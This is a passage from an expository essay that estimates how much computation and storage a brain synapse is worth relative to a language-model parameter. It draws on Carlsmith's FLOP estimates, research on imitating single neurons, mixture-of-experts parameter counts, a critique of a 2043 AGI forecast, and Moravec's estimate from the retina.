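Many older estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second, and the experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use 1 to 10. He assumed a lower rate mainly because spikes take energy. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that the energy supply of the human cortex allows an average of about 0.16 spikes per second. His figure rose only to 0.94 when he chose numbers that understated the energy needed for a spike. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the cells in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so seldom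 that researchers overlook them. The energy argument is the best reason to accept a low average. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the high end of every total below would be at least ten times larger.

### One operation per spike or a hundred

At the low end, Carlsmith allows one FLOP per spike. A program can imitate the spike's effect on the receiving cell's voltage by adding the synapse's strength to a running total. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or does not. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits of precision would be enough for the addition, which is more than the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated from the sizes of synapses.

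The high end of 100 FLOP allows for things that a single addition leaves out. The effect of a spike on the receiving cell rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and two spikes reinforce each other only if their effects overlap. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that reproducing this curve takes 40 FLOP per spike. Carlsmith rounded this single estimate up to 100 to allow for anything else he might have missed.

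The chance that a spike releases neurotransmitter ranges from below 0.1 at some synapses to above 0.9 at others. Imitating this randomness requires a random draw for each spike, which takes little computation, and most network models leave the randomness out altogether. At a synapse that releases on one spike in ten, the other nine spikes don't require an addition operation. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that the brain might still control this randomness in some complicated way, which nobody has ruled out.

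The strength of a synapse also changes with use, for a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds at a time. A burst of spikes can leave extra calcium in the tip of the axon, which makes the next release of neurotransmitter more likely, or it can use up the available neurotransmitter, which makes the next release weaker. A program could track these changes by keeping one or two extra numbers for each synapse and updating them at each spike. Carlsmith thinks 1 to 10 FLOP per spike would cover this.

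Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* records a somewhat higher estimate. Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at Google DeepMind, accepted a range of 1 to 100 FLOP, but his best guess was between 10 and 100. He could imagine that how strongly a synapse acts depends on recent spikes, the chemicals around it and the state of its receptors, as in a small machine with dozens of possible states. But he thought thousands of FLOP per spike would be "very strange", because a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms to compute with, and each is too noisy to support a long, exact calculation. He added that a complicated process adds much to the total only if the synapse must repeat it at nearly every spike. Many of the known complications are slower than that.

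Carlsmith's estimate depends more on another choice, which is to count no operations for a synapse when no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With an update every millisecond and one FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP per second, even though no new spike would have arrived for almost all of those updates. Carlsmith's choice is reasonable for estimating how much computation the brain's function requires. Present-day chips often perform operations that this estimate leaves out, because they usually multiply by zero just as they multiply by any other number.

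### The cost of learning

A brain changes its synapses while it uses them, so a fair estimate of its computation has to include the operations that update their strengths. Carlsmith calls this one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns. He compares several proposed learning rules and considers how much computation each would add.

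The simplest learning rules, called Hebbian rules, strengthen or weaken a synapse according to whether the cells on either side of it have been active. Some versions include a third signal. In Marblestone's example, the synapse strengthens if both cells were active and dopamine, a chemical that often signals reward, was present within the last three seconds or so. One such update might take 3 to 5 FLOP. Slow learning can still require some fast operations, because the synapse may have to record the two cells' activity immediately even if its strength changes much later.

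If the brain uses something like gradient descent, learning multiplies the compute needed to run the network. Experts told Carlsmith to expect roughly a doubling, but for language models the total is closer to triple. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, explains that this is because the backward pass does two calculations for each weight, one for how the error depends on the weight and one for how it depends on the weight's input. The synapses that Benna and Fusi imagined as rows of connected beakers would need more compute, since every beaker has a level to update. Carlsmith roughly estimates that they would take 2 to 30 times as much as a plain synapse. More elaborate learning methods also use the curvature of the error, and the compute they need grows much faster than the network, but Carlsmith found nobody who thought the brain uses them.

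Slow changes to synapses add very little computation. Over two weeks, adult mice lost and regrew only 3 to 5% of the spines in several parts of their cortex. Even if modelling the growth of a spine took millions of FLOP, this happens so rarely that it would add little to the computation needed for 10^14 spikes per second. Energy use weakly supports the same conclusion. By Lennie's figures, ordinary signalling accounts for more than half of the energy the cortex uses, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. The support is weak because a process that uses little energy can still take a lot of computation to imitate.

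Carlsmith concludes that learning probably needs no more than the 1 to 100 FLOP per spike he had already allowed for transmission, and perhaps much less. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording disagrees, because he suspects that the brain also tunes its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms into and out of a cell. Ion channels far outnumber synapses, so if he is right, counting FLOP per synapse would miss most of the learning.

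### The total, and what it is enough for

Multiplying 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second by 1 to 100 FLOP per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith allows a similar range for computing whether each neuron fires, leaving aside some very detailed neuron models that would need far more. He thinks other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that spread through the tissue and signals from non-neuronal cells, add little because they are mostly slower, rarer or less precise. His median estimate for matching the brain is about 10^15 FLOP per second, and he puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%.

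The range is narrow compared with that of published estimates, which AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists as 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP per second. Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to do the brain's tasks, while most of the highest estimates are of something else. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, for example, estimate that simulating a brain takes 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP per second, depending on whether the simulation includes only spikes or also the chemistry inside cells. A machine could do the brain's tasks without copying its chemistry.

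Carlsmith's 10^15 is an estimate of what would be enough, not of what would be equal to a brain. He compares the problem to building a bridge with bricks when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer who studies the steel bridge might become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need only 20,000. It makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equal" to.

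Counting a device's parts and how often they switch can greatly overstate how much it computes. The V100, a chip once common in AI, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, which switch in time with a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second, but the chip performs only about 10^14, 200,000 times fewer. Counting one FLOP per spike could overstate the brain's computation in the same way if one useful step takes many spikes. There is some evidence that it does. In groups of thousands of neurons, activity often follows only about ten independent patterns, so many of the cells may be repeating one another to overcome noise. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a smaller compute budget stronger than those for a larger one. But we can't use the chip to estimate how much smaller, because nobody knows which level of the brain corresponds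 to the chip's arithmetic.

### When a model uses a parameter

The number of operations per parameter is much easier to determine. In a dense language model, each parameter takes two FLOP per token, the multiplication and addition already counted in the formula for training compute. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the same rule, which gives about 350 billion FLOP per token for GPT-3. Unlike a synapse, a weight in a dense model is used even when its input is zero.

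The rule leaves out some computation that involves no parameters. A language model compares each token with those before it and mixes in information from the relevant ones, a step known as attention. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) shows that with the standard method, the ratio of the computation for these comparisons to the computation that uses the weights is about the length of the text in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width. GPT-3 had a width of 12,288 and read at most 2,048 tokens, so attention added only 1 or 2%. For a model of the same width with a million tokens of text, the comparisons would take about seven times as much computation as the weights, so a model that processes long texts can do much more work than its parameter count suggests. Many newer models avoid this by using kinds of attention that need less computation.

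Mixture-of-experts models depart from the rule in the other direction, since they leave most of their parameters unused for any given token. A small additional network selects the experts that process each token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time.

| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Share used | FLOP per token |
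|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 billion | 175 billion | all | 350 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 1 in 4 | 26 billion |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 1 in 31 | 26 billion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 1 in 20 | 98 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 50 billion (estimate) | 1 in 56 | 100 billion |

Trinity has more than eight times as many parameters as Mixtral but does the same amount of arithmetic per token. Kimi K3 has sixteen times as many parameters as GPT-3 but does less than a third as much arithmetic per token. The figures for Mixtral come from *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), those for Trinity from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), and those for Mistral Large 4 from Franzen.

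Companies build models this way because idle parameters hold knowledge that other tokens will need, and they take up memory but no computing time. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites a model with 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, that did better than dense models trained with six to seven times as much compute. It also examines the opposite approach, in which several layers share one set of experts, so one stored parameter can act several times on the same token. This saves memory without reducing the arithmetic.

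The brain is more like Kimi K3 than GPT-3 in that it uses only a small fraction of what it stores at any moment. At 50 tokens per second, a model spends 20 milliseconds on each token. In that time, about 1.4% of the brain's synapses receive a spike, at the average of 0.7 spikes per second that Olin-Ammentorp uses. Kimi K3 uses about 1.8% of its parameters for each token. The two percentages are close by coincidence, since the brain's figure depends on how long the chips take to process a token.

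### Weight sharing

Networks that recognize images use each parameter much more often. A typical one contains filters, which are small grids of weights that each respond to a simple pattern such as a vertical edge. A 3 × 3 filter has 9 weights. The network lays it over a patch of 3 × 3 pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the weight above it, and adds up the nine products, then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, so the filter uses the same 9 parameters for 50,176 × 9 = 451,584 connections between pixels and outputs.

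A brain can't slide a filter across the eye, so to look for the same edge everywhere at once it needs a separate group of cells for each position, and each of the roughly 450,000 connections needs its own synapse. For this one filter, each parameter takes the place of about 50,000 synapses. The average for a whole network is far lower, because later layers work on coarser grids with fewer positions. ResNet-152, a well-known image network, has about 60 million parameters and, according to Carlsmith, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image. At two FLOP per use, each parameter is used about 80 times per image.

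The brain also has no known way to keep its copies of a weight identical. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) notes that many neurons would need to have exactly the same weights, and that there is no evidence they do. A synapse has no access to the strength of its counterpart on the other side of the visual field. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) proposes a partial solution, in which links between neighbouring cells could bring their weights closer together during a phase resembling sleep. Networks that used this method performed about as well as networks with true weight sharing.

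Weight sharing may not be necessary if each copy is trained on enough examples. In *Learning in the Machine*, Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2019) trained image networks in which every position had its own weights. These networks matched ordinary ones when the training images also appeared in shifted positions, much as objects move across a person's view. The separate filters also became similar to one another. So a brain can probably learn its many copies from experience, but it still has to build and store them all, and a count of its synapses includes every copy.

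### Reuse over time

Language models also use one set of weights for every position in a text. One participant in an online discussion of Gwern Branwen's essay on human-like networks applied the same argument to them, suggesting that a parameter might stand for a circuit that the brain repeats thousands of times. Another, yorwba, replied that a synapse also acts repeatedly, whenever its input changes, although it handles inputs one after another rather than many at once. Likewise, a language model that writes one token at a time typically uses each parameter at most once per token.

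Both are right about different situations. When a dense model reads a 1,000-token prompt, it can process all the tokens together, using each weight 1,000 times in a single pass. A brain would need a thousand copies of its language areas to do that. But people take in words one after another, so the same synapses can process each word in turn, just as the same parameters process each token when a model writes. Weight sharing therefore makes a large difference to the comparison in vision, where the brain handles many positions at once, and little or none in producing language. The factor of 50,000 from an image filter shouldn't be applied to the whole brain.

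### A brain and a model with 5 trillion parameters

Suppose a dense model has 5 trillion parameters, about the size that Patel assumes for frontier models, and generates 50 tokens per second, which is realistic given that Kimi K3 generates about 62. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the model performs 5 × 10^12 × 2 × 50 = 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, half of Carlsmith's median for the brain. If only one parameter in twenty is active, as in Mistral Large 4, the total falls to 2.5 × 10^13, a fortieth of the median.

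| System | FLOP per second for each synapse or parameter | Total FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, low end (10^14 synapses) | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Brain, median (10^14 to 10^15 synapses) | 1 to 10 | 10^15 |
| Brain, high end (10^15 synapses) | 100 | 10^17 |
| Model, dense | 100 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Model, one parameter in twenty active | 5 on average | 2.5 × 10^13 |

The ratio r is the work of a synapse divided by the work of a parameter. With Carlsmith's median, r is between 0.01 and 0.1 for the dense model and between 0.2 and 2 for the sparse one. To perform 10^15 FLOP per second at this speed, a dense model would need 10 trillion parameters, and a sparse one would need 200 trillion, with 10 trillion active. Across Carlsmith's full range, r is between 0.001 and 1 for the dense model and between 0.02 and 20 for the sparse one.

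If we count only how often synapses and parameters are used, and ignore how many FLOP a spike is worth, r is lower. A synapse is used 0.1 to 1 times per second and a dense model's parameter 50 times per second, so r is between 0.002 and 0.02. For the sparse model, it is between 0.04 and 0.4. The earlier figure of 0.014 was calculated this way for a dense model. With either method, a parameter in a dense model probably does more work per second than a synapse, mostly because chips are fast and neurons rarely fire.

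The advantage shrinks if the model works at a human pace. People speak at roughly 3 tokens per second. At that speed the dense model would perform only about 3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, and r would be about 17 times higher. The comparison is then a little unfair to the model, because Carlsmith's total also covers the seeing, balancing and listening that a person does while talking. It includes learning too, which a model doesn't do when it is only writing. If the model also trained on every token, it would need about three times as much arithmetic.

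So r for operations is a poor guide to how many parameters a model needs. Engineers can change it by buying faster chips or making a model sparser, without changing what a parameter can store. A model with 10^14 parameters would have one for each synapse in the brain, on the low count. At 50 tokens per second, a dense model of that size would perform 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times Carlsmith's median. One as sparse as Kimi K3 would perform about 1.8 × 10^14, less than a fifth of the median.

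## Whether the complexity of a nerve cell raises the count

The estimates of storage and operations treat a nerve cell as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Real nerve cells do more than that, and some forecasters conclude that the brain is equal to a far larger network than its number of synapses suggests. Their argument has four premises:

1. A real neuron does more than compute a weighted sum.
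2. Copying one neuron accurately therefore takes many artificial neurons, with far more parameters than the neuron has synapses.
3. A network equal to the brain needs that many parameters for every neuron.
4. Human-level AI needs a network equal to the brain.

If all four are true, r is far above 1, perhaps in the thousands.

Neuroscientists broadly accept the first premise, mainly because of how dendrites respond to inputs. Excitatory synapses in the cortex mainly use AMPA receptors, which open whenever neurotransmitter reaches them, and NMDA receptors, which open fully only if the voltage around them is already high. When several inputs arrive together on one branch, each helps the others' NMDA receptors to open, and the branch can respond with a surge much larger than the sum of their separate effects. The cell's response therefore depends on which inputs arrive together as well as how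 many arrive.

Modeling a neuron's branches as separate units barely raises r, the number of parameters an accurate copy needs per synapse. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, describes a 2003 result by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel, who found that predicting the output of a pyramidal neuron, the main type of excitatory cell in the cortex, takes a network with at least two layers. Each unit in the first layer stands for a branch, and the second layer stands for the cell body. Since each synapse sits on only one branch, a cell with 10,000 synapses and 50 branches needs 10,000 weights for its synapses, plus a weight and a threshold for each branch. That makes about 10,100 parameters and an r of 1.01.

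### A seven-layer network for one cell

The best evidence that a nerve cell's complexity raises the count comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, which the journal *Neuron* published in 2021. They used a deep neural network to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, rather than recordings from living tissue. The simulation included 12 kinds of ion channel in each piece of dendrite.

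The researchers placed one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse on each segment of the simulated dendrites, 1,278 in all, and sent random spikes into them. Together the inputs delivered about as many spikes as 8,000 excitatory synapses firing once a second and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing four times a second. The cell fired about once a second. The researchers then trained artificial networks to predict whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

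As a trial run, they used a network with a single hidden unit to imitate a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a textbook model that adds up its inputs, lets the total fade and fires when it reaches a threshold. Every ordinary fully connected network they tried fit the pyramidal cell poorly. They succeeded with a convolutional network that had seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in all, and slid its filters along time instead of across an image.

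The network predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911. The AUC is the chance that the network assigns a higher spike probability to a random millisecond with a spike than to a random millisecond without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the threshold used for declaring a spike, the network still raised a false alarm in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two a second for a cell that fires once a second. Some of these may be near misses, since a spike predicted one millisecond early also counts as a false alarm.

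Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units did equally well, with an AUC of 0.9913. They also called the size of their network an upper bound, because their search might have missed a smaller one, and released their data so that others could look for it.

### A smaller network for the same cell

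In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues estimated that the convolutional network has about 10 million parameters, and they matched its accuracy using a model with fewer than 10,000.

The convolutional network is so large because it has no memory. Each unit in its first layer needs a separate weight for every input at every millisecond of the recent past it covers. With 1,278 inputs and 128 units, that is about 164,000 weights per millisecond. A real cell doesn't need to store its past this way, because the effect of each input fades. The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron imitates this fading with about 20 memory units, each a number that decays at its own rate. A small network updates them every millisecond from the new inputs and the current memory values. This version needs 53,000 parameters. A variant called the Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs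 on each of 45 branches and needs only 8,104 parameters, or 5,329 with 15 memory units and fewer inputs per branch.

| Imitation of the same simulated cell | Parameters | AUC | r, counting 1,278 inputs | r, counting 10,000 synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (Beniaguev and colleagues) | about 10 million | 0.991 | 7,800 | 1,000 |
| LSTM, an older network with memory | 266,000 | 0.991 | 208 | 27 |
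| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 0.992 | 41 | 5.3 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 0.992 | 6.3 | 0.8 |
| Smaller Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.992 | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The implied r for one cell is almost 1,900 times lower for the smallest accurate imitation than for the largest, so the higher figure mostly reflects how badly a convolutional network suits the task. Neither column is quite right for a real cell, because the simulation had only 1,278 separate inputs, while a real cell has thousands of synapses whose strengths can differ.

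A better estimate counts the parameters for individual inputs separately from those for the cell as a whole. In the two Branch-ELM versions, 2,925 and 4,500 parameters are weights on inputs. The other 2,400 to 3,600 describe how the cell combines its inputs. If each of 10,000 synapses had its own weight, the total would be 12,400 to 13,600 parameters, so r would be about 1.2 to 1.4. This is slightly too low, because the Branch-ELM also uses information about which inputs are neighbours on the dendrites, and is less accurate without it.

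If we count only what a brain learns, r may be even closer to 1. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that learning changes only the input layer of a cell's equivalent network, and that the deeper layers stay fixed because they describe how that cell works. All cells of one type could then share the same 3,600 parameters, much as an image network uses the same filter across a whole image. Cells could not share all of these parameters if each neuron also tunes its ion channels through learning, as Konrad Kording suspects.

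### How well simple models predict firing

Simple models do surprisingly well in some tests on real cells. In a competition that Renaud Jolivet and colleagues described in 2008, entrants had to predict the spikes of neurons injected with a varying current through an electrode. The best entries were integrate-and-fire models with one extra variable, such as a threshold that rises after each spike. But the electrode bypassed the dendrites, so the competition could not test whether dendrites make a cell complicated.

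Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, simulated a pyramidal cell from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, including its dendrites. The inputs arrived in patterns like those in a living brain. A weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a single curve, predicted more than 90% of the variation in the voltage at the cell body. More elaborate models improved on this only modestly.

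The integrate-and-fire model did much worse on the layer 5 cell, with an AUC of 0.912 and more than three times the voltage error of the Branch-ELM. The two results are compatible because the cells and inputs differed, and because predicting spikes to the millisecond is harder than following the general course of the voltage. Whether the extra precision matters depends on how much the rest of the brain relies on exact spike timing, which neuroscientists still dispute.

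### Human nerve cells

All the figures in the table are for a rat cell, and human cells are probably more complex. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) reviews models based on tissue that surgeons removed while treating epilepsy or tumours. In these models, a human cell from layers 2 and 3 can produce about 25 separate NMDA surges at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell.

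Some human dendrites also produce an unusual calcium spike when either of two groups of inputs is active, but not when both are. A single artificial neuron can't do this, because if each group is enough to make it fire, both together must be too. The smallest standard network that can do it has nine parameters, compared with three for the single neuron. For a cell with thousands of synapses, six more parameters add little to the count, as do the 50 needed to give each of 25 branches a weight and a threshold.

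A 2026 study by Ido Aizenbud and colleagues compared 12 simulated human cells with 12 simulated rat cells. *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers ran 12,000 ten-second simulations of each cell and trained the same kind of network, with three layers of 128 units, to predict its spikes. The network did worse on the human cells. Of 58 measurements of the dendrites, total surface area best predicted how poorly the network did, and giving the cells human-like NMDA receptors made them even harder to imitate.

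These results don't give a value of r, because Aizenbud's group used a network of the same size for every cell and measured how poorly it performed on each. They didn't measure how much larger the network would have to be. Their index is log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2, according to *FCI neuron TCNs*, the Hugging Face page where they share the trained networks. It is 0 at an AUC of 0.999 and 1 at an AUC of 0.9. The scores also depend on the network they chose, and the simulations left out some ion channels that nobody has yet measured well in human dendrites.

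Still, we can estimate how much the complexity of human nerve cells might raise r. Human cells in layers 2 and 3 have 15,000 to 30,000 synapses each, according to *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons*. Suppose that describing how such a cell combines its inputs takes 36,000 parameters, ten times as many as the larger Branch-ELM uses for the rat cell. Then r is between 2.2 and 3.4, even if no two cells share those parameters. The factor of ten is a guess, but it would have to be several thousand to bring r near 1,000.

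### A forecast based on the seven-layer network

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders used the work of Beniaguev's group to argue that AI was very unlikely to be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for a contest held by Open Philanthropy.

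Allyn-Feuer and Sanders began with estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second for the brain, from Carlsmith and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. They multiplied these by 1,000, because imitating one neuron had taken about 1,000 artificial ones, and by another 100, because a neuron can fire up to about 100 times a second and so must keep computing whether to fire. The result was 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP per second. They assumed that a chip performing 10^15 FLOP per second cost $2.50 per hour, so running one human-equivalent AI would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million per hour.

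Their target was $25 per hour, so the cost had to fall by at least four or five orders of magnitude. They expected better chips to provide no more than about two of those. They thought AI might need far less computation than a brain, or far more, and put the chance of reaching the target by 2043 at 16%. They then multiplied this by nine other probabilities, for conditions such as cheap robots and no war over Taiwan, and got 0.4%.

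The factor of 1,000 is unjustified. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say the network imitated "in-vitro data", meaning recordings from tissue in a dish, but it imitated a simulation. More importantly, they took a figure that Beniaguev's group had called an upper bound and treated it as a measurement. Ten million parameters for 10,000 synapses is 1,000 per synapse, but with the Branch-ELM the figure is close to 1.

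The case for the factor of 100 is stronger, because a neuron keeps integrating its inputs between spikes and counting only spikes leaves out some computation. But the cell does this work as a whole, so it does not have to be repeated at each synapse. If the Branch-ELM updates its 3,600 internal parameters 1,000 times a second at two FLOP each, a neuron takes about 7 million FLOP per second, and the 16 billion neurons of the cortex take about 10^17. That is the top of Carlsmith's range, but the essay's estimate is still 1,000 to 10,000 times higher. At the same 2023 price, this much computation would cost about $290 per hour. The complexity of neurons could therefore raise the number of operations much more than the number of parameters.

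The original 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second would have cost only $2.50 to $25 per hour in 2023, which already met the target, so nearly all the difficulty of that step in the forecast came from the two multipliers. Even if reaching the target cost were certain, the final probability would rise only from 0.4% to 2.5%. If a second step, making enough chips and electricity, were also certain, it would be 5.4%. Other steps keep the probability low, such as AI learning jobs faster than people do, which has a 40% chance in the forecast.

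### Does intelligence need an exact copy?

Even if an accurate copy of a neuron took thousands of parameters per synapse, it would not follow that intelligence needs them. A transistor is also hard to imitate exactly. Chip designers need to predict its current precisely, so they model it with formulas that have hundreds of adjustable parameters for effects such as leakage and temperature. In a finished digital chip, however, the transistor serves as a switch. A program can therefore run an old console's games by tracking the console's bits, without modelling its transistors.

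Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make a similar inference about synapses. They argue that a synapse would not need the hundreds of proteins it contains if its function were as simple as a single number. But a cell also needs proteins to build the synapse, supply it with energy, repair it and change its strength, just as a memory chip relies on complicated physics to store one bit.

The comparison with transistors is limited because engineers design digital chips so that small variations in current make no difference, whereas neurons evolved without any requirement that their parts be simple. In an analogue radio amplifier, the exact curve of the transistor's response does matter. So the example shows that a device can be hard to copy without its details being useful, but it doesn't show whether the details of a neuron are useful.

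Exact imitation is also hard in the other direction. An artificial neuron can add up thousands of precise products in far less than a millisecond. Real synapses release neurotransmitter so unreliably that it would take a great many real neurons to do the same sum as quickly and precisely. By the reasoning of the original argument, one artificial neuron would then be worth many real ones, and r would be far below 1. Each kind of neuron can't be worth many of the other, so the number needed for an exact copy doesn't show how much a neuron is worth.

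It is more useful to ask what a neuron can do with its complexity. Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, used the learning rule for a simple artificial neuron to train a detailed simulation of a layer 5 cell to sort up to 2,000 patterns into two groups. The simulated cell did about as well as the simple neuron. By contrast, *What can a neuron compute* (2026) reports that on harder tasks a pyramidal neuron made more use of NMDA surges and other nonlinear effects across its dendrites, and performed markedly worse without them. A cell like this can therefore work as a plain weighted sum or as something more powerful, but neither result shows which the brain mostly uses.

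Experiments on artificial networks suggest that some complexity in each neuron helps. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) divided a fixed number of parameters between adding ELM neurons and making each one more complex, and found that neurons of intermediate complexity worked best. When they quadrupled the layer's parameters in a task of predicting text one character at a time, the best choice moved from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

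Complex neurons can also make up for poorly chosen inputs. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) trained networks to recognize spoken digits. Simple neurons did better when each received a band of neighbouring sound frequencies than when each received random frequencies, but this advantage disappeared for the most complex neurons.

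These networks are small and all of one type, so the best balance may be different in a large language model. The results support the idea that complex neurons gave an evolutionary advantage. But the complexity uses parameters that could otherwise go toward adding more neurons, so it gives no reason to multiply the brain's synapse count by 1,000.

### Glial cells and chemical modulation

Some people would also raise the count to account for glial cells and chemical modulators. The brain has about as many glial cells as neurons. They feed and insulate neurons and clear away used neurotransmitter. Some also respond to neural activity and affect how synapses change. In 2013 Xiaoning Han and colleagues reported that mice with transplanted human glial cells learned faster than ordinary mice. Modulators such as dopamine and serotonin spread through the tissue and change how readily many neurons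 fire or learn, so the same circuit can behave quite differently when the mix of modulators changes.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge replies that such effects add only a few variables per neuron, very few compared with its thousands of synapses. Ten extra variables for a neuron with 7,000 synapses would raise r by about 0.14%. A modulator that reaches thousands of neurons adds even less, because one number can describe its level for all of them. The faster-learning mice are evidence that glial cells help synapses change, but not that glial cells store much themselves.

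Millidge's reply would fail if glial cells held separate, lasting information about each synapse they touch. One such variable per synapse would roughly double r, and ten would multiply it by about eleven. Some glial cells touch hundreds of thousands of synapses, and a small part of the cell can respond without the rest, so they could in principle store lasting information about each synapse separately. But nobody has shown that they do.

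## Comparing models with brain parts that do the same job

One can measure r without working out what each synapse or cell contributes, by comparing a model's parameter count with the synapse count of a piece of nervous tissue that does the same job. If a network with 10 million parameters did everything that a circuit with 100 million synapses does, r would be 0.1, whatever went on inside the synapses.

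This comparison assumes that the model does the tissue's job and that the tissue does nothing else, and both assumptions are weak. A network that labels photographs does only part of what the visual cortex does, since the cortex also judges distances, follows moving objects and guides the hands. Dividing the network's parameters by all the synapses in the visual cortex therefore makes r too low. But engineers rarely look for the smallest network that can do a job, and an unnecessarily large network makes r too high.

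### Moravec's estimate from the retina

The premises hold best for the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The neuroscientist Markus Meister gave several reasons in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019). Experimenters control exactly what light reaches the retina, and its signals flow almost entirely in one direction. Its job is also fairly clear. It turns light into nerve signals, processes them a little and sends them to the brain. Deeper in the brain, researchers often can't tell which features of the activity matter.

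*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computing power of the whole brain from that of the retina. About a million ganglion cells carry signals from the retina to the brain. Moravec treated each cell as signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image ten times a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied this figure by 100,000 to get 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

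Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is a weak check, because a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded about as plausible.

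Moravec predicted from the falling price of computers that a $1,000 machine would reach 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, put the date at about 2030 and described how the 10^14 estimate had changed. A version from the 1980s used the number of neurons instead of volume and came to only 10^13. Moravec switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The hardware forecast did well, since graphics cards costing about $1,000 can now perform roughly 10^14 low-precision operations per second.

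### The objection about hand-written code

*Parameter vs Synapse?* argues that Moravec's estimate is nearly worthless for predicting AI that learns. A programmer who understands edges can write a short, fast program to find them, but a network that learns the task from examples may need much more computation. The post estimates that the retina has about 10 billion synapses. If each synapse counts as one parameter, a network equal to the retina alone would have been as large as the biggest models of the time, and Moravec's estimate for the brain would be more than a million times too low.

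That factor is far too large for a computer that only runs a trained network. A model with 10^14 parameters that uses each one ten times a second, at two operations per use, needs 2 × 10^15 operations per second, which is only 20 times Moravec's figure. The poster was thinking of the computers that train networks, which need much more computing power.

Moravec knew that the kind of program mattered and wrote that the estimate was for "very efficient programs". The same 1998 paper described how programs for reading printed text had moved from hand-written rules to learning as computers became faster. But Moravec didn't work out what a learned retina would require, and the poster asked how many parameters it would need.

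### Learned models of the retina

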